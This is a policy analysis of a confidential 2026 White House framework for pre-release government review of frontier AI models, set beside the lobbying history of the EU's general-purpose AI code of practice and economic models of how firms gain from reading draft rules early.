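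It is therefore a little unclear what "complete" meant. According to SiliconANGLE, The Information expected companies to review a draft at the meeting, and Forlini could not establish whether the text was final. Officials probably had finished the version the order required but expected to revise it. For example, they told companies they might later add open-weight models. A company that first read the framework on 4 August had missed the chance to shape this version but could still try to influence a later one.

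Officials also told the companies that the text would stay private and that the White House would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. People in the industry worried that firms outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

### Which models it covers

Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them, most of whom spoke anonymously. Their descriptions largely agree, but outsiders cannot check the exact wording.

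Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported a definition of a covered model that refers to national security risks, while the test in the executive order measures only hacking ability. The two may be consistent if the benchmark determines what counts as a national security risk. If it doesn't, officials could decide that a model is covered for reasons unrelated to hacking, and a developer would find it hard to predict whether its model is covered.

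Once the NSA director has decided that a model is covered, people from several parts of the administration review it, with no single office in charge. During those weeks, the framework also limits how the developer's own staff can use the model. This addresses Nolan's point that many earlier proposals for governing AI ignored companies' internal use of unreleased models. Such use carries real risk, since an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in a July breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But the limits apply only during the review, and a company may have used the model internally for months before that.

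The framework's definition of a covered model excludes open-weight models, and another clause provides that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release. These exclusions do not appear to depend on where a model comes from. In practice they matter most to American developers, since Chinese companies were unlikely to submit their models to the US government anyway. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for dealing with Chinese models.

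There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. A review would also burden companies that are trying to catch up. The safety case against the exemption seems to get stronger as the gap closes. A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a review before release is the government's best chance to prevent harm from an open model.

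Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, met the president, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary in the last week of July, just before the framework was finished, according to Mitchell. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open models. No public evidence shows that the meetings led to the exemption, though their timing invites suspicion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave Axios another explanation, that the administration feared a few closed AI companies dominating the market more than it feared Chinese competition.

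OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the companies most likely to have covered models. Dahlkamp and colleagues gave the first two as examples, and the government was already seeing Google's models early. Whether Meta and Microsoft have covered models is less clear. Both develop advanced models, but the Center for American Progress put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead. Axios' sources said many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, so an invitation to the August meeting did not mean that a company had a model to submit. Nvidia's open models are exempt.

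### Attempts to get the text

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed records requests with four agencies on 7 August. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) sought the complete framework, the names of participating and invited companies, and the legal authority for the program. The group sued on 1 September, arguing in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records was "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review.

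About two weeks later, the government sent 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received them from the group, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the government was still withholding all seven pages of the framework.

Meanwhile, 28 organizations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology had written to the president. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, they argued that the government has a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that it might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

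The letter made three main arguments for publication. First, the public needs to be able to oversee a process that could restrict its access to new models. Second, sharing the text only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and enable regulatory capture. Third, Congress needs to know what the administration is already doing before writing a law. The second argument goes slightly beyond the evidence if some smaller firms attended in August, although they would still have seen the text later than the three companies that edited it.

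No frontier developer signed the letter. The groups that signed have very different views of regulation. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute generally want less of it, while Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress often want more. They could agree on the letter because it took no position on whether the framework was too strict or too weak, which none of them could have judged without reading the framework.

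The letter did not get the text released. Congressional Democrats were still asking for answers in early October, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it remained unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers and who can read it. So far, only descriptions of the framework appear to have leaked, not a copy.

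The administration has not announced a revised version either. At the end of September it publicized a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls. The commitment did not make the text of the August framework public.

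### How far the reasons for secrecy go

The White House has said little publicly about why it won't release the framework. It declined to comment to Axios and did not answer Semafor's questions about this. The official who spoke to Axios on 3 August said only that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell reported two defenses of the secrecy: national security, and that the document was still evolving.

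National security is a good reason to protect the benchmark. If its contents became public, attackers could learn which hacking techniques the government worries about most, and developers could train models to do well on those tests. But the order makes the benchmark and the framework separate tasks and requires only the benchmark to be classified. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

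The table applies the security argument to each part of the framework, based on the order and on press accounts of the text.

| Part of the framework | What is already public | Security case for withholding the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking benchmark and threshold | They exist, and the NSA director decides which models are covered | Strong |
| Protection of models under review | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on staff access | Strong for locations and technical defenses, weaker for the developer's duties |
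| Definition of a covered model | Closed-source, state of the art, a national security risk | Weak, apart from the threshold |
| Procedure and deadlines | Up to 30 days of government access; several offices take part | Weak |
| Trusted partners | They get early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure | Moderate for names, which could attract attackers; weak for how officials choose them |
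| Confidentiality and intellectual property | The order requires such terms | Weak, since these mostly protect companies |

On this reading, national security would justify blacking out some passages but not all seven pages. Federal records law requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the parts it may withhold. The administration could reply that sensitive details run through the whole document, which is possible. A judge could read the pages privately and decide whether the government has complied.

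The argument that the framework is still evolving seems weaker. NIST regularly publishes AI guidance as labeled drafts that it expects to revise, and an official had called the White House text complete. If an early version is published, companies may plan around terms that later change, but the White House showed the text to the companies that attended in August despite the same risk.

### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

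Under the framework, developers choose whether to submit a model. On paper, they do not need permission to release one, unlike companies under an ordinary licensing system, which a regulator can punish for selling a product without permission. Hoefer described the framework to Axios as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism".

Critics on both left and right argue that the framework works like licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress conceded that no single step had created a licensing system but argued that the steps together had. It saw the June controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other frontier developer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes new technology regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a more neutral analysis by the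 law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but points to the substantial machinery behind it, including the classified benchmarks and the review period.

The events of June only partly support the critics. They show that the administration was willing to take a model off the market and that OpenAI changed a launch at the government's request. But they happened before the framework existed, and a written procedure might make such interventions rarer. It is also unclear whether the government would treat a company that simply declined a review the way it treated Anthropic. The stated concern in that case was misuse of the models by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic had been in a legal and political fight with the Pentagon since February. Even the Center for American Progress acknowledged that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos.

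Later evidence gives the critics somewhat more support. Most of the records the government withheld in October were messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access. If officials decide which customers may use a model first, they have real control over the start of its release. But under the order, the developer and the government choose those partners together, so a message clearing a partner might only confirm a name the company had proposed.

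Supporters of the framework can answer that companies may decline. In July, after the action against Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service warned that the review would have gaps if major developers refused to take part. But a source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A company might volunteer for that reason without being threatened.

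Which side of the dispute is right depends on what the government would do if a leading developer declined a review and released a powerful model anyway. If the government did nothing, the framework would look voluntary. If the Commerce Department responded with export controls without separate evidence of danger, the critics would be largely right. No public case has tested this yet, and developers have little reason to create one.

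Publishing the framework would show whether it promises that a developer can decline without consequences, though it would not settle the question, because officials could still use their other powers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may still have their copies of the July draft, but a company that first read the framework on 4 August would have to invoke any such promise from memory.

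## What developers' comments add, and how they changed the European code

The White House consulted a narrow group of companies, but it had good reason to consult developers, who know things about frontier models that officials can't easily find out. Without that knowledge, officials may require tests that don't work or overlook dangers that only developers have seen.

### What developers know

A developer learns what a new model can do before anyone else, as Anthropic did with the hacking ability of Mythos. Before the announcement, outsiders could have tested the model only with Anthropic's permission.

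Developers also know how testing works in practice, and several comments on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, drew on that knowledge. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a rule on the credentials of a company's own testing teams. It explained that in large organisations researchers may devise a test while security staff or other engineers run it. A rule based on doctorates could therefore miss many of the people involved. The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists a doctorate as one of several possible qualifications.

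Another unsigned paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, included a proposal for less detailed rules on protecting a model's weights, so that companies could match the protection to the risk. It didn't describe any company's actual defences, which would be hard to do safely in a document that anyone can download. Confidential conversations with officials are probably easiest to justify when the subject is security.

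Finally, developers know how burdensome a safeguard is for them. The lobbyists who commented on the third draft objected to an assessment due four weeks after a company notified regulators of a new model. They argued that in most cases the company would have to write the assessment before it had finished training the model, so it would be incomplete and misleading. Officials who have never trained a model could easily miss such a problem. But neither paper estimated the money or staff time any safeguard would take, so officials could not judge from them how heavy the burden was.

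Officials can collect much of this knowledge without showing anyone a draft, by requesting test results, testing models themselves or hiring people from the industry. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the European code recommended more hiring and pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A badly timed deadline is harder to catch without sharing the draft, because someone who knows the work usually has to read the clause to notice the problem.

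### How much officials can learn from a biased expert

The company that knows most about a safeguard usually also wants the government to reach a particular conclusion about it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who wants a particular outcome.

In the simplest version of their model, the right answer is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The expert knows the number and the official does not. The expert can send any message without effort or penalty, and nobody can check it. The official then chooses an answer. The official wants to choose the true number, while the expert wants a choice that is higher by a fixed amount, b, which both sides know. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the official's choice and the choice that side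 wanted. For a safety standard, the scale could run from the strictest rule at 0 to the most lenient at 1.

Suppose b is 0.05. If the official believed exact numbers, the expert would add 0.05 to each one. The official would expect this and subtract 0.05, and the expert would then add more, so exact reports are not credible. A vague report can be credible if exaggerating would push the official's choice too far even for the expert.

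The expert in effect divides the scale into ranges and tells the official which one contains the truth. The official chooses the middle of that range. At the border between two ranges, the expert must be indifferent between the two messages, which makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. With N ranges, the extra lengths add up to 2N(N−1)b. The ranges fit on the scale only if this total is less than 1, so the largest N that meets this condition is the largest number of distinct messages.

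When b is 0.05, this sum is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the expert can send at most three distinct messages. Dividing the remaining 0.4 equally among the three ranges gives lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53.

| Expert's message | Range that contains the truth | Official's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The rule should be strict | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| The rule should be moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
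| The rule should be lenient | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

If the truth is 0.13, for example, the expert wants 0.18. That is about 0.12 from both 0.07 and 0.30, so the expert gains nothing by exaggerating.

Even this biased expert's advice cuts the official's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. An expert with a smaller bias, b, can convey more detail, using up to seven different messages when b is 0.01. Once b reaches 0.25, the official learns nothing from the expert.

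The ranges get longer toward the end of the scale that the expert prefers. A developer therefore tells officials quite a lot when it asks for a strict rule on its own products, while a request for a lenient rule only narrows the answer to about half the scale.

In this model, if the official let the expert decide, the squared error would be b squared, or 0.0025, much lower than the 0.016 that comes from listening to the expert's advice. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that handing over the decision beats asking for advice whenever the bias is small enough. This supports letting companies write their own standards, but only if officials know that the companies' interests are close to the public's.

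The result changes when officials can check the evidence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 what happens when an expert can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Applied to AI companies, their reasoning is that the company with the best test results publishes them. Officials then assume that the silent companies have worse results, which gives the next-best company a reason to publish too, and so on. This breaks down if officials can't tell whether a company ran the test, because a silent company may simply have no result.

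A second expert with opposite interests can also help. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied an official who consults two well-informed experts in turn. They found that consulting both is never worthwhile when the two are biased in the same direction, but always worthwhile when they are biased in opposite directions. By that reasoning, five developers who all want a lighter rule may tell officials little more than one would. Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts know the truth, but a civil society group has usually had no access to a developer's unreleased models, so it can challenge the company's arguments more easily than its facts. An independent tester or a rival developer that would gain from a stricter rule might do better.

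Real consultations differ from the model. Officials don't know how biased a developer is, and they don't always know in which direction, since a large company may welcome a rule that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The developer may be mistaken about its own AI system. It also expects to deal with the same officials again, which gives it some reason to be honest.

The most important difference between the model and the European code is that the code is voluntary, so a company can refuse to sign it, while the expert in the model must accept whatever the official chooses. If a company threatens to refuse, officials may change a clause without learning anything about whether it was right.

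### Who took part in writing the code

Outsiders can look for the effects of developers' comments in the European code because its drafters published three drafts before the final text. The AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, sets obligations for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. It sets further obligations for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. The code describes one way to meet these obligations. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and the drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have such a model.

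The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, according to Euronews (2025). They led four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Euronews reported about 1,000 participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, counted nearly 400 approved organisations. One organisation can send several people, which may explain the difference.

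An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The first draft then drew 354 and the second 336, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anyone could read the drafts, but the drafters, unlike NIST, invited written comments only from working group participants and registered observers. They also allowed less time for comments than NIST did. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared in mid-November 2024, with comments due on November 28.

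Developers could also attend separate workshops with the experts who led the groups. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. Sources told the investigators that other participants never received the minutes of these workshops, despite a promise to share them. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments.

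Civil society groups got their own workshop on 24 March 2025, after the third draft came out. BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* thanked the organisers for it but acknowledged that the scope for substantial changes was limited by then.

In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the overall membership, but developers had the smaller meetings, where they could talk directly to the people writing the text.

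The campaign groups also criticised Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the consultants that helped the Commission run the process. Microsoft had picked Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of several large technology companies. The Centre's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. In June 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups were about to file a complaint with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies.

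Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, which could affect how much weight an argument received. The investigators did not show that the consultants distorted any comment. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they interviewed, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and many of their sources were anonymous. But the published drafts confirm that the developer workshops took place. Torchio and Goodger (2025), researchers at the European Policy Centre, a think tank, reached a milder conclusion in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*. They judged that the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully but had become less open around the time of the third draft.

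Separate workshops are defensible as a way to learn technical facts from the few companies that have them. Withholding the minutes is harder to defend, because opponents can expose a developer's exaggeration only if they know what the developer said.

### The list of systemic risks

Every draft listed dangers that each company signing the safety chapter would have to assess. The table shows the changes to that list and to the rules on outside assessment before a model's release.

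| Text | Risks that every signatory must assess | Outside assessment before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six, including large-scale discrimination | "Sufficient" independent testing |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Only if the model might add new risk or the company lacked expertise |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination moves to an optional list | A requirement |
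| Final code, July 2025 | Four, with non-discrimination only an example of other risks to consider | A requirement with two exceptions |

The first draft's six risks were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and discrimination. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) merged automated research into loss of human oversight and added a second tier of risks, such as privacy violations and major accidents, which companies only had to consider.

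In confidential papers to EU member states, Google and Microsoft then asked in identical wording for illegal discrimination to be moved to the optional tier. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the papers. The third draft made the change, so a company had to check for discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

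Other participants wanted the opposite. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the AI Act itself refers to international work that treats discrimination and privacy harms as risks. Civil society groups warned in a joint letter, which CDT (2025) also published, that the optional list made the code unfit as a model for later standards. Members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had passed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025).

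This is fairly strong evidence of influence, because two large developers asked for a specific change that many others opposed, and the next draft contained it. But the companies also had a legal argument. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. CDT answered that powerful models would make existing harms much worse because so many products depend on them.

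The Commission's AI Office had also noted in the second draft that the risk lists might fit better in its own guidelines, so officials may already have had doubts. The companies could have changed the drafters' minds or supported a change the drafters were already considering. Identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated or borrowed from a common source, such as a trade association. Krishna and Morgan's reasoning implies that the second paper should have added little to the first, though officials might have counted it as a separate opinion.

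Lobbying did not always work. The unsigned paper on the third draft asked the drafters to make harmful manipulation optional too, arguing that the risk depends on how a company builds a model into a product. The final code kept manipulation as one of its four specified risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

Torchio and Goodger welcomed the final version for no longer ranking systemic risks in tiers. The tier labels are gone, but every signatory must treat the four specified risks as systemic. When looking for other risks, companies now have to draw on a long list of examples, including non-discrimination, though each company decides whether discrimination qualifies as systemic. The change that Google and Microsoft wanted has therefore largely survived.

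### Assessment by outsiders

The first draft called for "sufficient" independent testing before a company released a model, but left open when such testing was appropriate and who could do it. The second draft required outside assessment if a company could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if the company lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk itself.

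The drafters explained this change in the text. Developers in particular had worried that there were too few qualified assessors, that outside assessment could be unnecessary and burdensome, and that it could turn into a system of pre-approval. Others had insisted on mandatory testing. The drafters wrote that, "to address these concerns", they had specified when outside assessment was needed. They added that companies could disagree with an assessor's recommendations and did not have to follow them.

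The explanation is the clearest evidence of developers' influence on the code, because the drafters themselves connected the objections to the new wording. It also shows the limits of that influence, since the drafters refused to make outside assessment entirely voluntary, as some commenters had wanted.

The first draft would also have had companies send their safety reports to the AI Office before putting a model on the market. The second draft made the reports due only at release, a change the drafters mentioned as part of their answer to developers' concerns. Torchio and Goodger criticised the final code for keeping this timing, because regulators may learn of a new danger too late. The White House framework goes further and includes a review before release.

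Lobbyists tried again after the third draft. The unsigned paper proposed that the code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when three conditions were all met: the model posed additional risks, the company lacked expertise, and the company could find qualified assessors. The second draft had conditions much like the first two, but it required assessment if either one was met.

The drafters did not accept this. In the final code, independent evaluators must test a model in addition to the company's own staff, and a company can no longer avoid this by pointing to its own expertise. It can skip outside testing only if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that counts as a safe reference, or if the company searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

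The exception for safe models is probably easier for established developers to use. A company needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, and under the code it is presumed to have that knowledge of any model it built itself. A newcomer with no earlier model would need comparable information about another developer's model. The lobby papers contain no request for this advantage, and it may be a side effect of a sensible rule.

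Experts outside the companies were more favourable to audits than developers were. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts about third-party audits before a model's release. Depending on the type of risk, 62 to 87 percent agreed that audits would effectively reduce it, and 98 percent thought them technically feasible. These findings do not fully answer the developers, who had also argued that there were too few qualified auditors. The final code addresses that problem by allowing for cases where a developer looks for a qualified auditor and cannot find one.

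### Changes that are harder to trace

Some changes went beyond any known request. The second draft contained key performance indicators, such as the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. In an unsigned paper, lobbyists asked the drafters to make these indicators as streamlined and outcome-focused as possible. The third draft dropped them all, and the drafters said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Other commenters may have asked for this, or the drafters may have decided that the indicators were not worth the effort.

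The final round is the hardest to follow because the drafters published no text between the third draft in March 2025 and the finished code on 10 July, more than two months after the original deadline of 2 May. During that time, the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, alleged that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Torchio and Goodger reported that experts from the working groups also described a lack of transparency in those months.

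During this period, the drafters removed the assessment due four weeks after notification, which lobbyists had requested in the unsigned paper on the third draft. Companies must still review their general safety frameworks when they have reason to doubt them. The lobbyists had a good practical objection, so the drafters may have agreed with it on the merits. Without an intermediate draft or an explanation, outsiders can't tell why the drafters made the change.

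The first two drafts had a separate commitment on protecting whistleblowers, which the final code lacks. No developer is known to have asked for this late change, and neither unsigned lobby paper mentioned the subject. The drafters seem to have thought such protection mattered, because their closing statement called current legal protections limited and recommended a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers. They also mentioned "challenging legal constraints" in drafting the chapter, which may explain the change. EU law on whistleblowers applies to violations of the AI Act in any case.

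Copyright was more contentious than safety. A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The second draft asked companies to conduct "copyright due diligence" on third-party datasets. After Google and Microsoft objected to the copyright measures, the third draft asked only for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information.

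### Who signed, and where the code stands

Throughout the drafting, developers could threaten not to sign the code. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign unless the code changed significantly, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. Because so few companies were likely to have the most capable models, each refusal would have made the code noticeably less useful. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that the Commission wanted to give developers "enough to get them to sign".

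The threat was weaker than it would have been for a purely voluntary standard, because the AI Act applies to companies whether they sign or not. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. Torchio and Goodger reported that the AI Office promised signatories a one-year grace period for models released after 2 August 2025 and more leniency over fines.

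Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. As of January 2026, Meta was the most prominent company to have refused, and the major Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

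Google's signature fits the view that concessions persuaded companies to sign, but it doesn't prove that the concessions were necessary. Google may have been bargaining when it cast doubt on whether it would sign, and the promise of a grace period may have mattered more than any change in wording. Meta did not sign despite the concessions.

The code was still in use in September 2026, when the European Commission was offering it in three chapters and updating the list of signatories. Companies have had to meet the underlying obligations since August 2025, and under the AI Act's original timetable the Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. The Commission can now check whether signatories do what the code asks, including hiring outside evaluators.

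The next review is due by 2027. Torchio and Goodger want it to require interim safety reports before a model's release and to restore the whistleblower protections. They also want the Commission to adopt official procedures for drafting such codes, because EU law has none. Until the Commission adopts them, it can decide for itself whether to publish drafts of the next version and which companies to meet while writing it.

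## What a company gains by reading a draft early

A company that reads a draft standard before its competitors do can start preparing sooner and plan its next model and budget around the text, even if officials ignore every edit it sends. If the draft is still open to changes, the company can also object before officials have settled on a position. How much this is worth depends on how hard the standard is to meet and who has to meet it.

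### A head start in months

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company needs six months to comply with a new rule, and the rule applies two months after the government publishes it. If the company first reads the text on publication day, it will be four months late. Reading a draft three months earlier would reduce the delay to one month.

| | Outsider | Early reader |
|---|---|---|
| Starts preparing | On publication | 3 months before publication |
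| Is ready | 6 months after publication | 3 months after publication |
| Must comply | 2 months after publication | 2 months after publication |
| Is late by | 4 months | 1 month |

The delay equals the preparation time minus the notice period and any head start, with a minimum of zero. In this example, a head start of more than four months doesn't shorten the delay any further. If the government gave six months' notice, nobody would be late and a head start would not help.

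The calculation assumes that the draft doesn't change. If officials later rewrite a clause, a company that built its systems around the old wording has wasted some of that work. The company can reduce this risk by starting with the parts of the draft that are likely to stay, such as secure storage for the model.

The White House framework has no known compliance deadline, but some companies saw the text much earlier than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft in July, about a month before a second group of companies first read the text on 4 August. The text was still secret at the end of October, nearly three months later, so uninvited companies had yet to read it. The main terms leaked to the press within a day or so, which narrowed the gap, but a developer cannot design a secure test environment from a news story that says only that it must be "high-security".

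### Planning around a threshold

If a standard applies only above a threshold, a company that knows the threshold can try to stay below it. In France, where many labor rules start at 50 employees, economists have found unusually many firms with 49. An AI developer could weaken a model's hacking ability or release a smaller version first. Under the August framework, it could also publish the model's weights, since open-weight models are exempt. Weakening the model might be what a safety standard should encourage, unless the developer merely trains it to do badly on the government's test.

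A developer probably can't learn the exact threshold from the framework, because it depends on a classified benchmark. The order's text in the Federal Register says agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn more about the threshold from regular contact with officials than from the seven-page document.

Developers could do some planning from the public June order alone. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's note on the order, advised them to consider whether their release schedules should allow for 30 days of government access. The companies that read the framework early also learned how close to launch a model should be when they submit it, and that their own staff would have limited use of it during the review. A developer that relies on its newest model to help build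 the next one would want to know about that limit well in advance.

### Objecting before positions harden

Objecting early may have helped industry shorten the government's review period, which fell from 90 days in the May draft of the executive order to 30 in the signed version. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR, so they got most of the cut they wanted, though the president may have had his own reasons for it. People who preferred 90 days could not easily defend that number until the draft leaked in late May.

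Research on other agencies also suggests that private contact helps. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee 2011) compared what 133 parties wanted when they commented early on 19 federal transportation rules with what the agency did next. Parties that had some off-the-record contact with officials had an estimated 82 percent chance of getting the change they wanted, compared with 58 percent for parties that had none. The measure was rough, recording only whether the agency moved toward more or less regulation.

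Companies and their trade associations made up only 31 percent of the parties with private contacts in the study, and they rated their own influence lowest. Government bodies, mostly state transportation departments, made up 39 percent and rated theirs highest. Early contact can therefore help many kinds of participants. All of these parties could read a public notice first, so the study measures the value of private conversations more than the value of seeing a text early.

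Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, estimated the dollar value of meeting regulators before they propose a rule. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published logs of its meetings with outsiders about new financial rules. Libgober tracked share prices in the minutes and hours after the Fed announced each rule. Companies that had met Fed staff before a rule was proposed collectively gained between $1.5 billion and $5 billion more than their most similar competitors that had not. Companies that sent written comments did no better than their closest peers when the final rules came out. For meetings held after the proposal, the estimates were negative but too imprecise to mean much.

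Libgober warned against concluding that the meetings caused the gains. A company may be more likely to ask for a meeting when it already expects to benefit from a rule, and he couldn't fully rule that out by matching similar companies. Biguri and Stahl found a similar pattern in *Who Pays a Visit to Brussels?*, where meetings with European Commissioners were associated with unusually high share returns for American companies.

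Companies that object early sometimes want a vaguer rule rather than a lighter or clearer one. Libgober found that some companies wanted this from the Fed, since vaguer rules would leave more to later negotiation. The undefined terms in the August framework could suit a developer that talks to officials every week for the same reason, although no developer is known to have asked for them.

### Spreading a fixed cost

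Much of the cost of complying with a standard may be the same for a large company and a small one. Suppose compliance costs $5 million whatever the company's size. That is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and 10 percent for one that takes in $50 million.

Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) made this argument about state AI laws, saying that large firms may be able to absorb compliance costs that are harder on startups. The group was campaigning for a single federal standard, so it had reason to emphasize the burden. Comparing costs with revenue can also exaggerate the burden on AI startups, many of which are funded mainly by investors. If the smaller company in the illustration had raised $1 billion, the same $5 million would be 0.5 percent of its funds.

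Reading a draft early reduces the $5 million cost of compliance only by avoiding some rushed work. Complying sooner may matter more. If the smaller company could not sell anything until it complied, being four months late would cost it about $16.7 million in sales, and being one month late about $4.2 million. The three-month head start would then be worth $12.5 million in sales, more than twice the cost of compliance. This is a worst case, since most companies could keep selling their existing products. It also applies only under a binding rule, because a voluntary framework does not stop anyone from selling.

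### When a costly rule helps the companies that pay for it

A company might support an expensive rule if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) points out that this can be easier than driving competitors out with low prices, because the dominant company doesn't have to lose money first. The paper adds that a mandatory product standard could exclude rivals at almost no cost to that company.

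In the model, one large company sets the price and many small ones follow it. A new rule raises the small companies' marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit. They supply less, so the large company can charge more without selling any less. It profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost.

With the large company's output held constant, the price rises by the following share of the increase in the small companies' marginal cost:

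(1 − m)s / [(1 − m)s + d]

Here m is the large company's market share. When the price changes by 1 percent, the small companies' supply changes by s percent and customers' demand changes by d percent.

Suppose the large company has half the market, s is 2 and d is 1. A rule that adds $10 to the small companies' marginal cost then raises the price by half that amount, $5. The large company earns $3 more per unit if the rule adds $2 to its average cost, and $5 less if the rule adds $10. The strategy is more profitable when customers can't easily do without the product. If d were 0.25, the price would rise by $8.

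A rule that treats every company the same can still raise profits across an industry if newcomers can't easily enter. This can happen when the rule raises the cost of producing one more unit by more than it raises the average cost per unit, and customers have few alternatives. The companies can then raise the price by more than their average cost rises.

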